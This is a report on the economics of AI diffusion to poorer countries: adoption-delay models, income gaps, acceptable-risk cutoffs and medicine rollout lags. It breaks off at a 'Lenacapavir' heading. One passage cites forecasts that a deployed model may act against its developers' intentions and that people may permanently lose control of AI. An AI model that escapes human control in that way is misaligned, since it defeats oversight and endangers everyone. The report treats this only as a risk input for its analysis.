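Productive adoption means using AI in ways that change how goods and services are produced, not just having access to a chatbot. It has barely started even in rich countries. Fan and Nguyen cite company surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, pooled in 2026, in which most firms reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment so far. So nobody can yet measure how far poorer countries trail in productive adoption.

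Past experience suggests that a country can have access to a technology without using it productively. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), another IMF working paper, gives the example of tractors imported into sub-Saharan Africa, which often stood idle or lost money because farmers lacked credit, fuel and repair shops. Imam and Temple expect the same with AI. They describe the divide between rich and poor countries as a "conversion gap", a difference in the ability to turn cheap machine intelligence into higher productivity.

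A model by Rafael Latham-Proença, who works on economic growth at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, turns these obstacles into a number of years. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Firms give a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. The cost of doing a task by machine falls steadily:

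machine cost = ω × κ × e^(−λt)

Here κ is how hard the task is to automate, t is the number of years since the wave of automation began, and λ is the rate at which machine costs fall each year. The factor ω covers everything that makes machines more expensive or less useful in a particular country, including interest rates, tariffs, power cuts and a shortage of engineers. The cost of human labor, c, is the wage divided by the worker's output.

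The machine becomes the cheaper option when its cost falls to c, which happens in year

t = (1/λ) × ln(ω × κ / c)

Subtracting the frontier economy's date (F) from the poorer country's (P) gives the delay. The difficulty of the task, κ, is the same in both places and cancels out, leaving

D = (1/λ) × ln[(ω_P / c_P) / (ω_F / c_F)]

So D depends on the poorer country's cost disadvantage (how much worse the trade-off between machines and people is there) and on how fast machines get cheaper. If machine costs halve every h years, D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage).

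Suppose a task costs $20 by hand and $40 by machine in a frontier economy. In a poorer country it costs $4 by hand and $80 by machine, because firms there pay more for credit and spare parts. The machine costs twice as much as the worker in the frontier economy and 20 times as much in the poorer country, a tenfold disadvantage. If machine costs halve every three years in both countries, frontier firms switch to machines after three years and firms in the poorer country after about 13. The delay, D, is about ten years, and it would be the same for any other task with a tenfold disadvantage.

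| Cost disadvantage of the poorer country | Machine costs halve every year | Every 3 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 4.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 30 times | 4.9 years | 15 years | 25 years |

Comparing wages alone exaggerates the disadvantage. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the blog post that accompanies the model, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000 by using the robot. If machine costs halve every three years, the wage ratio of 32 would put D at about 15 years. But the right comparison is the cost of getting the same work done. If the worker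 in Lilongwe gets a third as much done because they lack good equipment, the disadvantage drops to about 11 and D to about ten years.

Latham-Proença settles on ten years as the central value for two reasons. First, Comin and Mestieri's arrival lags put poorer countries about six to eight years behind for the internet, PCs and cellphones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use technologies less once they have them. Second, the formula gives ten years for a tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time. The formula is weak support because nobody has measured the disadvantage, which Latham-Proença admits can't be estimated directly, and a threefold or thirtyfold disadvantage would be about as easy to defend. The ten years therefore rest mostly on the historical lags and a judgement about how much to add to them.

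### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

When the leading economies grow at a constant rate, a country that stays ten years behind them is always poorer by the same proportion. That proportion increases when their growth speeds up, even if the lag is still ten years. Coefficient Giving compares this to a mountain stage in cycling, where two riders 30 seconds apart are much further apart in metres once the leader starts going downhill.

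Latham-Proença assumes that growth in frontier economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, as machines take over all the remaining tasks. In poorer countries, ordinary growth is 2.5%, and AI adds the same boost D years later. To isolate the loss from the delay, the model compares a poorer country that receives the boost at once with an identical country that waits ten years.

| Years since the takeoff began | Growth with no delay | Growth with a 10-year delay | Income with no delay, as a multiple of income with the delay |
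|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12.7% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18.5% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 4.95 |

The income gap at any moment depends on the part of the boost that the first country has already had and the second has not. Once both are growing at full speed, that is always the last D years of the full boost, B. The first country is then richer by a factor of

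e^(B × D)

A boost of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years give a factor of e^1.6, or about 4.95. The gap stops widening in year 25, and nothing in the model closes it afterwards.

A country that gets AI late is still far better off than it would be without AI. Average income in low- and middle-income countries other than China is about $4,200 a year. In the model, after 25 years it would be about $7,800 with ordinary growth, $22,000 with AI after a ten-year delay, and $108,000 with AI and no delay. The comparison that matters for accepting risk is between how a poorer country fares with AI and without it, whereas Latham-Proença asks what faster adoption would be worth.

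The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption of 18% annual growth. Latham-Proença took that figure from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which assumes that machines can do everything people do. In their model, $1 of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. They subtract 10 cents for wear and tear and 4 cents for people's impatience, then divide by a curvature of 2, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. The result is 18% growth, which would require people to invest 56% of their output. Shortages of land, energy or materials could hold growth well below 18%, while automated research could push it higher.

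Economists who study AI mostly expect it to raise growth by far less than 16 points. Coefficient Giving notes that many of them expect an effect of tenths of a percentage point. In a "rapid-progress" scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected growth of about 5% in 2050, three points above normal. If AI raised growth by three points, a ten-year delay would leave the late country's income about a quarter lower than that of a country without the delay. At Jones's growth rate of 10%, eight points above normal, the country without the delay would be 2.2 times as rich as the late one.

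Latham-Proença tested the main inputs by changing one at a time. The table shows the welfare losses over the first 25 years as a share of the loss in the central case, and the last column applies e^(B × D) to each.

| Change from the central case | Welfare loss over 25 years | Eventual income gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (D of 10 years, 18% growth, 15-year takeoff, all tasks automated) | 100% | 5.0 times |
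| D of 5 years | 60% | 2.2 times |
| D of 20 years | 123% | 24.5 times |
| Machines take over half of the remaining tasks | 37% | 1.8 times |
| Machines take over three quarters of them | 64% | 2.7 times |
| 10% growth under full automation | 52% | 2.2 times |
| 30% growth under full automation | 170% | 16 times |
| Takeoff lasts 30 years | 40% | 5.0 times |
| Takeoff lasts 5 years | 147% | 5.0 times |

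Doubling the delay, D, from 10 to 20 years adds only 23% to the loss because the calculation stops at year 25, when the late country has had just five years of AI-driven growth, and most of the loss comes after that. The welfare figures also assume logarithmic utility. If the utility function were more curved, the large losses near the end of the 25 years, when incomes have already risen, would count for less.

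In the model, the length of the takeoff and the delay both depend on how fast machine costs fall, although the table treats them as independent. If costs fall three times as fast, machines take over the whole range of tasks in a third of the time, and the poorer country's disadvantage also disappears in a third of the time. A five-year takeoff would therefore go with a D of about three years, and a 30-year takeoff with about 20. Latham-Proença calls the combination of a fast takeoff and a long lag "internally strained". In the risk calculation, growth speeds up immediately, so a D of several decades requires obstacles that cheaper machines don't remove.

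The model doesn't cover what happens after 25 years. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap remains. If the boost fades, the late country catches up, because its boost continues after the frontier has slowed down. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens further. Poorer countries could also close the gap by growing faster than the frontier for a time, but Coefficient Giving thinks this is plausible only if growth comes from ideas, which countries can copy for free, and not from machines that somebody has to buy.

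### Reasons to expect a longer lag

Coefficient Giving published an objection from Rasmus Andersen, author of the *AGI Growth Atlas*, who commented on a draft. The model has poorer countries follow the frontier's path a fixed number of years later, but historically most of them never completed that path. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Much of the world still doesn't have reliable electricity or make full use of computers, generations after their invention. The few countries that did catch up usually started by exporting goods made with cheap labour and investing the profits in machinery. If AI takes over low-wage work, poorer countries may lose this way of catching up.

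Latham-Proença largely accepts this in the blog post, calling the model's assumption that every country eventually gets the same boost "probably too optimistic" and saying that a lower ceiling on automation in poorer countries would represent the problem in the model. If machines took over three quarters of the remaining tasks in a poorer country and all of them at the frontier, growth would settle at about 12% a year in the poorer country and 18% at the frontier. The poorer country would then fall behind by roughly another four months every year, so no fixed D could describe the lag.

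Other obstacles lengthen the wait but don't make the shortfall permanent. Each doubling of machine costs relative to the frontier adds one halving time to D, so a poorer country that pays twice as much to buy and run a robot waits three more years. Interest rates are already higher in poorer countries, and Coefficient Giving expects an AI boom to raise them further by drawing savings towards the frontier. Power cuts, poor roads and missing data also lengthen the wait, because they reduce what a machine can do for its price. About 11% of people in the South have no electricity, by Microsoft's figures, and many more have a supply that isn't good enough to run a factory.

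The model leaves out one obstacle, the difference in the kinds of work each economy depends on. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and a large part of America's output comes from banking, law, software and consulting, while Mali depends more on farming and mining. Even if every task were automated ten years later in Mali than in America, Mali's growth would rise less in the early years because the tasks that machines can do first make up less of its economy. Most of the increase would come only once robots were capable and affordable.

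Imam and Temple provide the most worrying evidence, although it predates AI. Using 1,097 observations of countries over five-year periods, they sorted countries into four groups by their level relative to the frontier on each measure, and estimated how long countries stay in the lowest group. On average, a country takes 16 years to leave the lowest group for capital per worker, 32 years for education and other human capital, and 44 years for total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. A country in the lowest group for total factor productivity therefore has only about a one in nine chance of moving up in any five years. Countries seem to acquire machines and schooling much faster than they learn to combine them well.

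The pace also varies with human capital. Countries in the upper half for human capital take an average of 28 years to leave the lowest-productivity group, compared with 79 years for those in the lower half. Imam and Temple caution that this doesn't show that schooling causes the faster escape, because schooling tends to come with better management, finance and government. They also don't forecast how AI will spread. Exit time also differs from D, since a country could get AI's benefits on schedule and still stay in the lowest group if all the other countries advanced too. But if productive adoption of AI depends on the same abilities, the countries that lack them may have to wait several decades.

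### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

AI could supply some of the missing abilities itself. Coefficient Giving imagines a model such as Claude filling the gap at a chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough chemical engineers. Fan and Nguyen cite an experiment in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service staff at a call centre by 15% on average, and by more among the less experienced and less skilled. If AI does the same for whole countries, the ones with the fewest experts have the most to gain. But the experiment took place in a working company with computers, customers and managers, and a shortage of such companies is part of the problem in poor countries.

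Imam and Temple argue that to help poorer countries catch up faster, AI would have to make it easier to learn about a technology, check that it works, adapt it and use it, in the places where people find those things hardest. Mobile phones did something like this for fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala, who began to compare prices at different markets before choosing where to land their catch. The phones spread quickly because they removed a specific obstacle and needed little else. An AI model that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph could be similar, while one that reorganises a factory needs much more in place to work.

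The language barrier may fall fast, because the companies that train the models can lower it from abroad. Microsoft links the jump in Japanese and South Korean use to models that work better in those languages. Accuracy in Japanese on one general-knowledge test rose from about 50% with a 2023 OpenAI model to about 80% with a 2024 one, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to nine. Use in Laos, which had lagged because of its language, rose 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and use in Vietnam and Cambodia rose about 25% each. This evidence concerns the number of users, so it is stronger support for a shorter delay in access than for a shorter delay in production.

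The rewards for adopting AI may also be larger than for any earlier technology. Comin and Mestieri's lags come from tractors, telephones and the internet, and a firm or government that could double its output in a few years with AI would try much harder to adopt it. Latham-Proença gives this argument some weight but thinks it applies only where people could adopt AI and choose not to. Higher rewards won't quickly produce foreign currency, power stations or engineers. Robots may also be scarce at first, and makers would then sell them to firms in high-wage countries, which can pay the most.

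Poorer countries can gain without automating anything, by importing what AI makes cheaper elsewhere. A cheap electric car or a new drug raises living standards wherever it was made, and the risk calculation depends on consumption. This is probably the best reason to think that welfare will rise sooner than the use of AI in local production would suggest. But people need income to buy imports, and a country that sells clothes or call-centre work may lose its customers to machines. Coefficient Giving expects demand to grow for minerals, energy and tourism, which would help countries that can supply them. Ethiopia's garment factories, by contrast, would have to compete with Chinese ones that are already automating.

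Finally, D would shrink if the frontier slowed down. Unions and regulators in rich countries might delay the automation of jobs there, while governments with less capacity to regulate allow it. Coefficient Giving doubts that this would make much difference, because competition gives the United States, China and Europe an incentive to keep rules light. If rich democracies did regulate heavily, the Gulf states and the better-off middle-income countries would be better placed to take advantage than the poorest ones.

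### A range for D

The lowest defensible value of D is about five years. People in the South are already about three years behind in using chatbots, and production should take longer to change than habits do. Five years is also about how long it takes to offset a threefold cost disadvantage if machine costs halve every three years. This value suits a country with dependable electricity, experienced managers and factories that can take a new machine, or a world where machine costs fall so fast that everyone's disadvantage soon disappears.

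Ten years is a reasonable middle value, but Latham-Proença says that 15 and 20 years also deserve real weight. The upper end is about 25 years, which is how long a thirtyfold disadvantage would take to disappear if it halved every five years. A delay that long is hard to reconcile with very fast growth at the frontier unless the main obstacles are things like power grids, credit and management, which improve more slowly than machine prices fall. These probably are the main obstacles in many poor countries.

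A range of 5 to 25 years leaves out countries that may never get the full boost. For a country with little schooling, weak firms and unreliable power, the history of electricity and productivity suggests a delay of 40 or 50 years, or permanently smaller gains.

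## How a delay lowers the risk one country should accept

One change adapts Jones's calculation to a country that has to wait. Jones assumes that consumption grows at 10% a year from the day of deployment. Here, it keeps growing at 2% for D years and then speeds up to 10%, while the whole risk of catastrophe still falls on the day of deployment. This extension and its results are this reference's own, but they use Jones's formula and inputs (an effective discount rate of 2% and a life-year worth six years of consumption). The waiting country starts at the American level of consumption, so the delay is the only difference between it and a frontier economy.

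### The gain from AI after a delay

Let U₀ be welfare without AI and G the gain from AI, so welfare with AI is U₀ + G. With γ = 2 and no delay, U₀ is 325 and G is 16.7.

For the first D years, people in the waiting country consume the same amount with or without AI, so those years add nothing to G. From year D onwards, the country follows the path the frontier economy followed D years earlier, but its gain is smaller for two reasons. The first is discounting, which multiplies the value of welfare that arrives D years later by e^(−r × D).

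The other is that the country has been getting richer in the meantime. With ordinary growth of g₀ = 2% a year, its consumption in year D is already e^(g₀ × D) times today's. The part of yearly welfare that depends on consumption is c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ). If consumption is higher by that factor both with and without AI, the difference between the two paths shrinks by a factor of e^(−(γ − 1) × g₀ × D). Multiplying the two factors gives

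G(D) = G(0) × e^(−(r + (γ − 1) × g₀) × D)

and the cutoff follows as before:

δ*(D) = G(D) / (U₀ + G(D))

At γ = 2, the exponent is 4% a year, 2% from discounting and 2% from the country's growth, so the gain halves about every 17 years. A 20-year delay multiplies the gain by 0.45, cutting it from 16.7 to 7.5. The cutoff is then 7.5 / 332.5, or 2.3%. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), U₀ is 350 and G(0) is 200. The gain then shrinks by only the 2% a year from discounting, because the country's growth during the wait doesn't reduce it.

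| Delay (D) | Cutoff at γ = 1 | Cutoff at γ = 2 | Cutoff at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 5 years | 34% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 10 years | 32% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 years | 28% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 25 years | 26% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 40 years | 20% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 50 years | 17% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

At γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 4.0% to 1.9% as the delay grows from 5 to 25 years, which is the likely range. The curvature of utility still matters more than the delay. A country with logarithmic utility that waits 50 years accepts far more risk than a frontier economy at γ = 2.

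The factor that shrinks the gain is the same for any growth path that reaches the country D years late, and it doesn't depend on the value of a life-year. For example, if growth took 15 years to climb from 2% to 10%, in line with Latham-Proença's takeoff, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 3.8% with no delay and 1.7% with a 20-year delay. Both are lower than with a sudden jump, but the delay still removes a little over half of the cutoff.

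A bigger boost does little to make up for a delay. If AI gave a country infinite consumption, but only after ten years, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 4.9%, the same as for 10% growth that starts at once.

### The net risk burden

If the actual risk is known, the same model also gives the size of a country's gain or loss. The net risk burden is a country's expected welfare without advanced AI minus its expected welfare with it, risk included:

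net risk burden = U₀ − (1 − δ) × (U₀ + G(D))

The table shows the burden at γ = 2 as a percentage of U₀, the welfare the country expects over its whole future without AI. A positive number means the country loses. A burden of 1% is as bad as a 1% chance of everybody dying with nothing in return.

| Delay (D) | Risk of 1% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.1% | −3.0% | −0.9% |
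| 5 years | −3.2% | −2.1% | 0.0% |
| 10 years | −2.4% | −1.4% | +0.7% |
| 20 years | −1.3% | −0.3% | +1.8% |
| 25 years | −0.9% | +0.2% | +2.2% |
| 40 years | 0.0% | +1.0% | +3.0% |

With a 2% risk, a country gains 3.0% of lifetime welfare if AI's benefits arrive without delay and 0.3% if they arrive 20 years late, but it loses 1.0% if they arrive 40 years late. The gain becomes a loss at a delay of about 23 years, which is within the plausible range. With a 1% risk this happens at about 41 years, and with a 4% risk at about five. As the delay grows, the loss approaches the size of the risk, because the country bears the danger and gets almost none of the benefit.

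With logarithmic utility, a 2% risk would be worth taking even for a country that had to wait 160 years for AI's benefits. So anyone who would reject a risk of this size because of delay must think the curvature of utility is well above 1.

### When the risk comes, and who bears it

The calculation assumes that all the risk falls on the day of deployment. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating two kinds of risk. "Step" risk comes with each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. "State" risk builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use, because each month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions.

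If most of the risk is step risk and the advances come quickly, a one-time risk is a fair approximation. Gan's scenario takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. These numbers are the group's judgements, and losing control may not kill everybody. But 18 months is short compared with a delay of 5 to 25 years, so on this timetable almost all of the danger would come before a poorer country saw any of the growth.

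Every country can accept somewhat more risk if the danger is spread over a longer period. If the same total risk falls evenly over the 20 years after deployment, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 5.8% for a country with no delay and from 2.3% to 2.7% for one that waits 20 years. People in both countries live some of their lives before much of the danger arrives, so the delay lowers the cutoff by about the same proportion as before. The proportion is also similar if AI carries a small, constant risk every year forever. The highest acceptable yearly risk is then about 0.10% with no delay and 0.044% with a 20-year delay.

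The risk might instead grow as the world gets richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner modeled a yearly extinction risk that rises with the logarithm of consumption, for example because a larger economy creates more dangerous technology and pollution. At a curvature of 1.5 or 2, their planner would essentially never develop the AI. This case is worse for a late country than for the frontier, because the frontier's consumption would raise the risk for decades while the late country was still growing at 2%.

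They find that a planner should accept an immediate, one-time risk of at most 0.28%, assuming a curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI-driven growth of 30% a year. That is far below the cutoffs above, even though they assume much faster growth than Jones, because they put a much higher value on being alive. Their formula sets welfare to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. It looks as though they entered consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar. That ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times for Jones. Using Jones's value and keeping their other inputs would raise the cutoff to about 16%, so the 0.28% is weak evidence that the acceptable risk is that small. A 20-year delay would still cut their figure by a little over half, to about 0.13%.

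A poorer country might also face more or less danger than the frontier. The cutoff applies to the country's own risk, so a country that faced half of the frontier's risk could accept a frontier risk twice as high. A country's risk would have to be below about 46% of the frontier's to fully offset a 20-year delay. Some countries might face that much less risk from a war fought with AI weapons, but an engineered pandemic would probably be worse in countries with weak health systems, and extinction would kill everyone.

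### Growth during the wait

In the model, AI has no effect on a country until year D. But growth could slow during the wait if AI takes over the export work that Abungu and colleagues worry about, and cheaper imports and useful chatbots could speed it up. The table shows how the cutoff at γ = 2 changes with the growth rate during a 20-year wait. In each case, the country would have grown at 2% without AI, and it grows at 10% after the wait.

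| Growth during the 20-year wait | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| +4% a year | 3.2% |
| +3% | 2.8% |
| +2% (no effect) | 2.3% |
| +1% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 0.9% |
| −1% | Almost zero |

The effect is large because the loss comes early, when discounting has barely reduced it and people are still relatively poor. If incomes fell by 1% a year for 20 years, the later boom would only just offset the loss, so the country would have no reason to accept any risk.

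The gain from AI should be measured against the growth a country would have without it. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post for the effective altruism movement, applied this to Jones's simpler model, in which a planner decides how many years to run a risky AI. Jones assumed that consumption stays constant whenever the AI is off. Houlden instead let it grow at 2% a year and spread the risk over the years of use. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. With more curved utility, the planner never turned the AI on.

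The cutoff also varies among poorer countries, depending on how fast they would grow without AI. A country that grows at 4% a year without AI, as several Asian economies have for decades, gains less from a jump to 10%, and after a 20-year wait its cutoff at γ = 2 is only 0.7%. If growth without AI is 0.5%, the cutoff after the same wait is 5.8%, higher than the frontier's, because AI is nearly the country's only prospect of getting much richer. A stagnant economy therefore has more reason to accept the risk, provided that AI does speed up its growth. The conditions that keep it stagnant, such as unreliable power and weak firms, are also reasons to doubt that AI will.

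Jones also models a world without AI as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this is wrong if dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already exist. New technology can then lower total risk by providing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to want to pay for more safety. They find the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

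δ should therefore measure the risk that AI adds minus the risk that it removes. If advanced AI eliminated a 1% chance of extinction from other causes, the cutoff at γ = 2 would rise by about one percentage point, from 4.9% to 5.8% with no delay and from 2.3% to 3.2% with a 20-year delay. Poorer countries would get this benefit as soon as richer ones, because preventing a catastrophe protects every country at once. But AI could also increase the other risks, for example by making pathogens easier to design, so the correction could raise or lower the cutoff.

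### A boost that comes weakened, or never

If the faster growth never comes, the cutoff is zero. Welfare is then the same with AI as without it, so G is zero and any risk makes the country worse off. This holds for every curvature and discount rate.

Many countries may end up between the full boost and none, as they did with electricity and computers. In the model, a lower growth rate after year D can represent this:

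| Growth after the delay | Cutoff with no delay | Cutoff after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 4% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 6% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 18% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

These cutoffs are for γ = 2, and they rise by less with each extra point of growth. Raising growth from 2% to 4% gives half the gain of raising it from 2% to 10%. A country that gets only part of the growth boost therefore keeps a larger share of the cutoff than of the boost.

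A government that isn't sure whether its growth will speed up should weight the gain by its probability. If the wait would be 20 years, a one-in-three chance that growth never speeds up lowers the risk cutoff from 2.3% to 1.5%, about the same as adding ten years to the delay. For the poorest countries, doubt about whether the gains will ever come may matter as much as the length of the wait.

### The discount rate

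The effective discount rate affects both the size of the gain and the value of the future that a country puts at stake. At γ = 2, these are the cutoffs for different rates:

| Effective discount rate (r) | No delay | 20 years | 40 years | 20-year cutoff as a share of the cutoff with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 46% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 56% |
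| 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 66% |

With a high discount rate, people care little about the distant future, so they will risk it for gains that come soon, but they also care little about gains that come late. With a low rate, the delay matters less and the risk matters much more. As r approaches zero, the value of all future years grows without limit, but the gain from AI is at most 40 units even with no delay, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same ceiling. The cutoff therefore falls to zero for every country, whatever its delay. Jones shows the same thing for an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once. When he cut the effective rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff at γ = 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%.

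The delay matters even to a planner who doesn't discount. The last column of the table levels off near 67% because a country that grows at 2% for 20 years is richer when the boost comes and so needs it less.

With logarithmic utility, patience raises the cutoff instead. Welfare has no ceiling, so the gain from AI keeps growing along with everything else, and the cutoff rises towards 80% for every country as r approaches zero, with or without a delay. Growiec and Prettner write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, but in their results this holds consistently only when the curvature is 1 or less, so that welfare has no ceiling. At a curvature of 1.5 and AI-driven growth of 30%, the tolerated risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%.

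The right discount rate depends on whose welfare counts. In *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a selfish person with no other reason for impatience discounts the future at their own yearly chance of dying plus the yearly chance of human extinction. A family, or a planner who cares about later generations, subtracts the birth rate from that sum, because new people replace those who die. In a stable population, births and deaths cancel, leaving only the extinction risk. Jones's 2% would then be entirely impatience. A government that gave people equal weight no matter when they live would use a much lower rate and should accept much less risk.

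Their main finding is that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction also become more impatient, since having more children can't insure against it. If people believed that causes other than AI carried an extra 1% chance of extinction every year, r would rise from 2% to 3%. In the delay model with γ = 2, this would raise the cutoff for acceptable AI risk from 4.9% to 5.5% for a country with no delay, but lower it from 2.3% to 2.1% for a country that waits 20 years.

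The rate also depends on population growth. If two countries are equally impatient but the population of one grows 1.5 percentage points faster every year, its effective rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, because more of the people whose lives are at stake haven't been born yet. After a 20-year wait, its cutoff is 1.3%, compared with 2.3% for the slower-growing country. Many of the countries likely to wait longest have fast-growing populations. But this example probably exaggerates the difference, because the formula assumes that the faster growth continues forever, and birth rates usually fall as countries get richer. The difference also depends on counting the welfare of people who don't yet exist. A planner who cared only about people alive today would ignore births and give both countries the same cutoff.

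## Health gains and the delay in medicines

The calculation so far leaves out any effect of AI on health. But an AI that could raise growth fivefold would probably also find new medicines, and longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do. Jones considers the case where AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable-risk cutoff then rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. Curvature therefore makes little difference here, although it matters a lot for income gains.

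If health gains matter this much, so does when they arrive. Medicines have often reached most people in poorer countries ten or twenty years late, although the newest HIV drug reached Africa within months.

### Why longer lives count for so much

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how many years people can expect to live. Extra consumption only makes those years better, up to a ceiling that people in rich countries have nearly reached.

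With a 1% death rate, the effective discount rate is 2%, so a person's future is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50 discounted years of life. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5% and raises the total to 66.7 years. A planner who takes a 25% risk of losing those 66.7 years can expect 50, the same as without AI. Longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25%, and faster growth justifies some additional risk. In Jones's welfare units, U(with AI) is 7 / 0.015 − 1 / 0.115 = 458, compared with 325 without AI. Faster growth alone would have produced only 16.7 of that 133-unit gain.

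Even infinite consumption adds little to this. If AI made consumption infinite immediately and also halved mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 30.4%.

Once AI extends lives, greater patience raises the acceptable risk instead of lowering it. At an effective discount rate of 0.55%, Jones's cutoff is only 3.1% for infinite consumption alone, but 91% if AI also halves mortality. The 91% figure is an extreme case, because halving mortality takes the discount rate almost to zero and makes the future enormously valuable. It also assumes that birth rates stay the same, so the population grows faster forever. Jones therefore gives a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling everybody's lifespan then doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%.

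### How late medicines arrive

After a regulator approves a medicine, someone has to start supplying it, and it then has to reach most of the people who need it. The medicine doesn't lower a country's death rate much until then, which can be decades after approval.

Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, tracked when 642 new drugs first went on sale in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. They used market research data on launches because approval records were patchy and approval doesn't mean a drug is on sale. In high-income countries, a quarter of the drugs were on sale within two years of their first launch anywhere. In low-income countries, that took nine years. The frontier-relative lag, D, was therefore about seven years for the fastest quarter of drugs. The lag for a typical drug must be longer, because across all countries fewer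 than half of the possible launches had happened even after 20 years. Some of the missing drugs were obsolete or of little local use, but even among drugs good enough for American regulators to approve, the average country had only 54% within ten years.

HIV treatment shows how long a medicine can take to go from first supply to wide coverage. Doctors in rich countries began using combinations of three drugs in late 1996. Brazil began offering treatment to everyone who needed it the same year, according to *Using cost-effectiveness analyses to inform policy*, a study of Thailand's HIV programme, but most other developing countries waited. In 2002 only about 300,000 people worldwide were on treatment, *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices* reports, and by late 2007 about 3 million were. *Global HIV statistics* (2026), from the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS),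 gives 16.8 million for 2015, or 47% of everyone with the virus, and 32.1 million for 2025, or 78%. Treatment took about 20 years to reach half of the people with HIV. Not all of that was delay, since doctors at first reserved treatment for more advanced disease, but even in 2011 only 54% of the people who met the criteria were receiving it.

Childhood vaccines were even slower. The table combines figures from *Strengthening the Expanded Programme on Immunization in Africa* and *New Vaccine Introductions in WHO African Region between 2000 and 2022*. Hib is a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia, and rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea.

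| Vaccine | First licensed | African countries using it in 2005 | African countries using it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 1981 | 70% | All 47 by 2014 |
| Hib | 1985 | 26% | All 47 by 2022 |
| Rotavirus | 2006 | Not yet available | 38 of 47 by 2022 |

The rotavirus date is that of the European licence. An earlier American vaccine came out in 1998, but its maker withdrew it a year later over fears that it caused a dangerous bowel blockage. For this reason, *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries*, a study of the time vaccines take from approval to first use, counts from 2006. The introduction dates record when a country added a vaccine to its national programme, not when most of its children received it.

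The wait for vaccines seems to have shortened, and poorer countries don't always come last. By 2021, according to *Status of New Vaccine Introduction*, 75% of low-income countries had introduced rotavirus vaccine, compared with 51% of high-income countries, where rotavirus rarely kills. For the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer, the figures were 29% for low-income countries and 88% for high-income ones.

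Covid-19 vaccines reached poorer countries quickly but spread slowly within them. Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, in February 2021, less than three months after Britain began vaccinating. But by the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three quarters in rich countries, which had bought most of the early supply.

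### Lenacapavir

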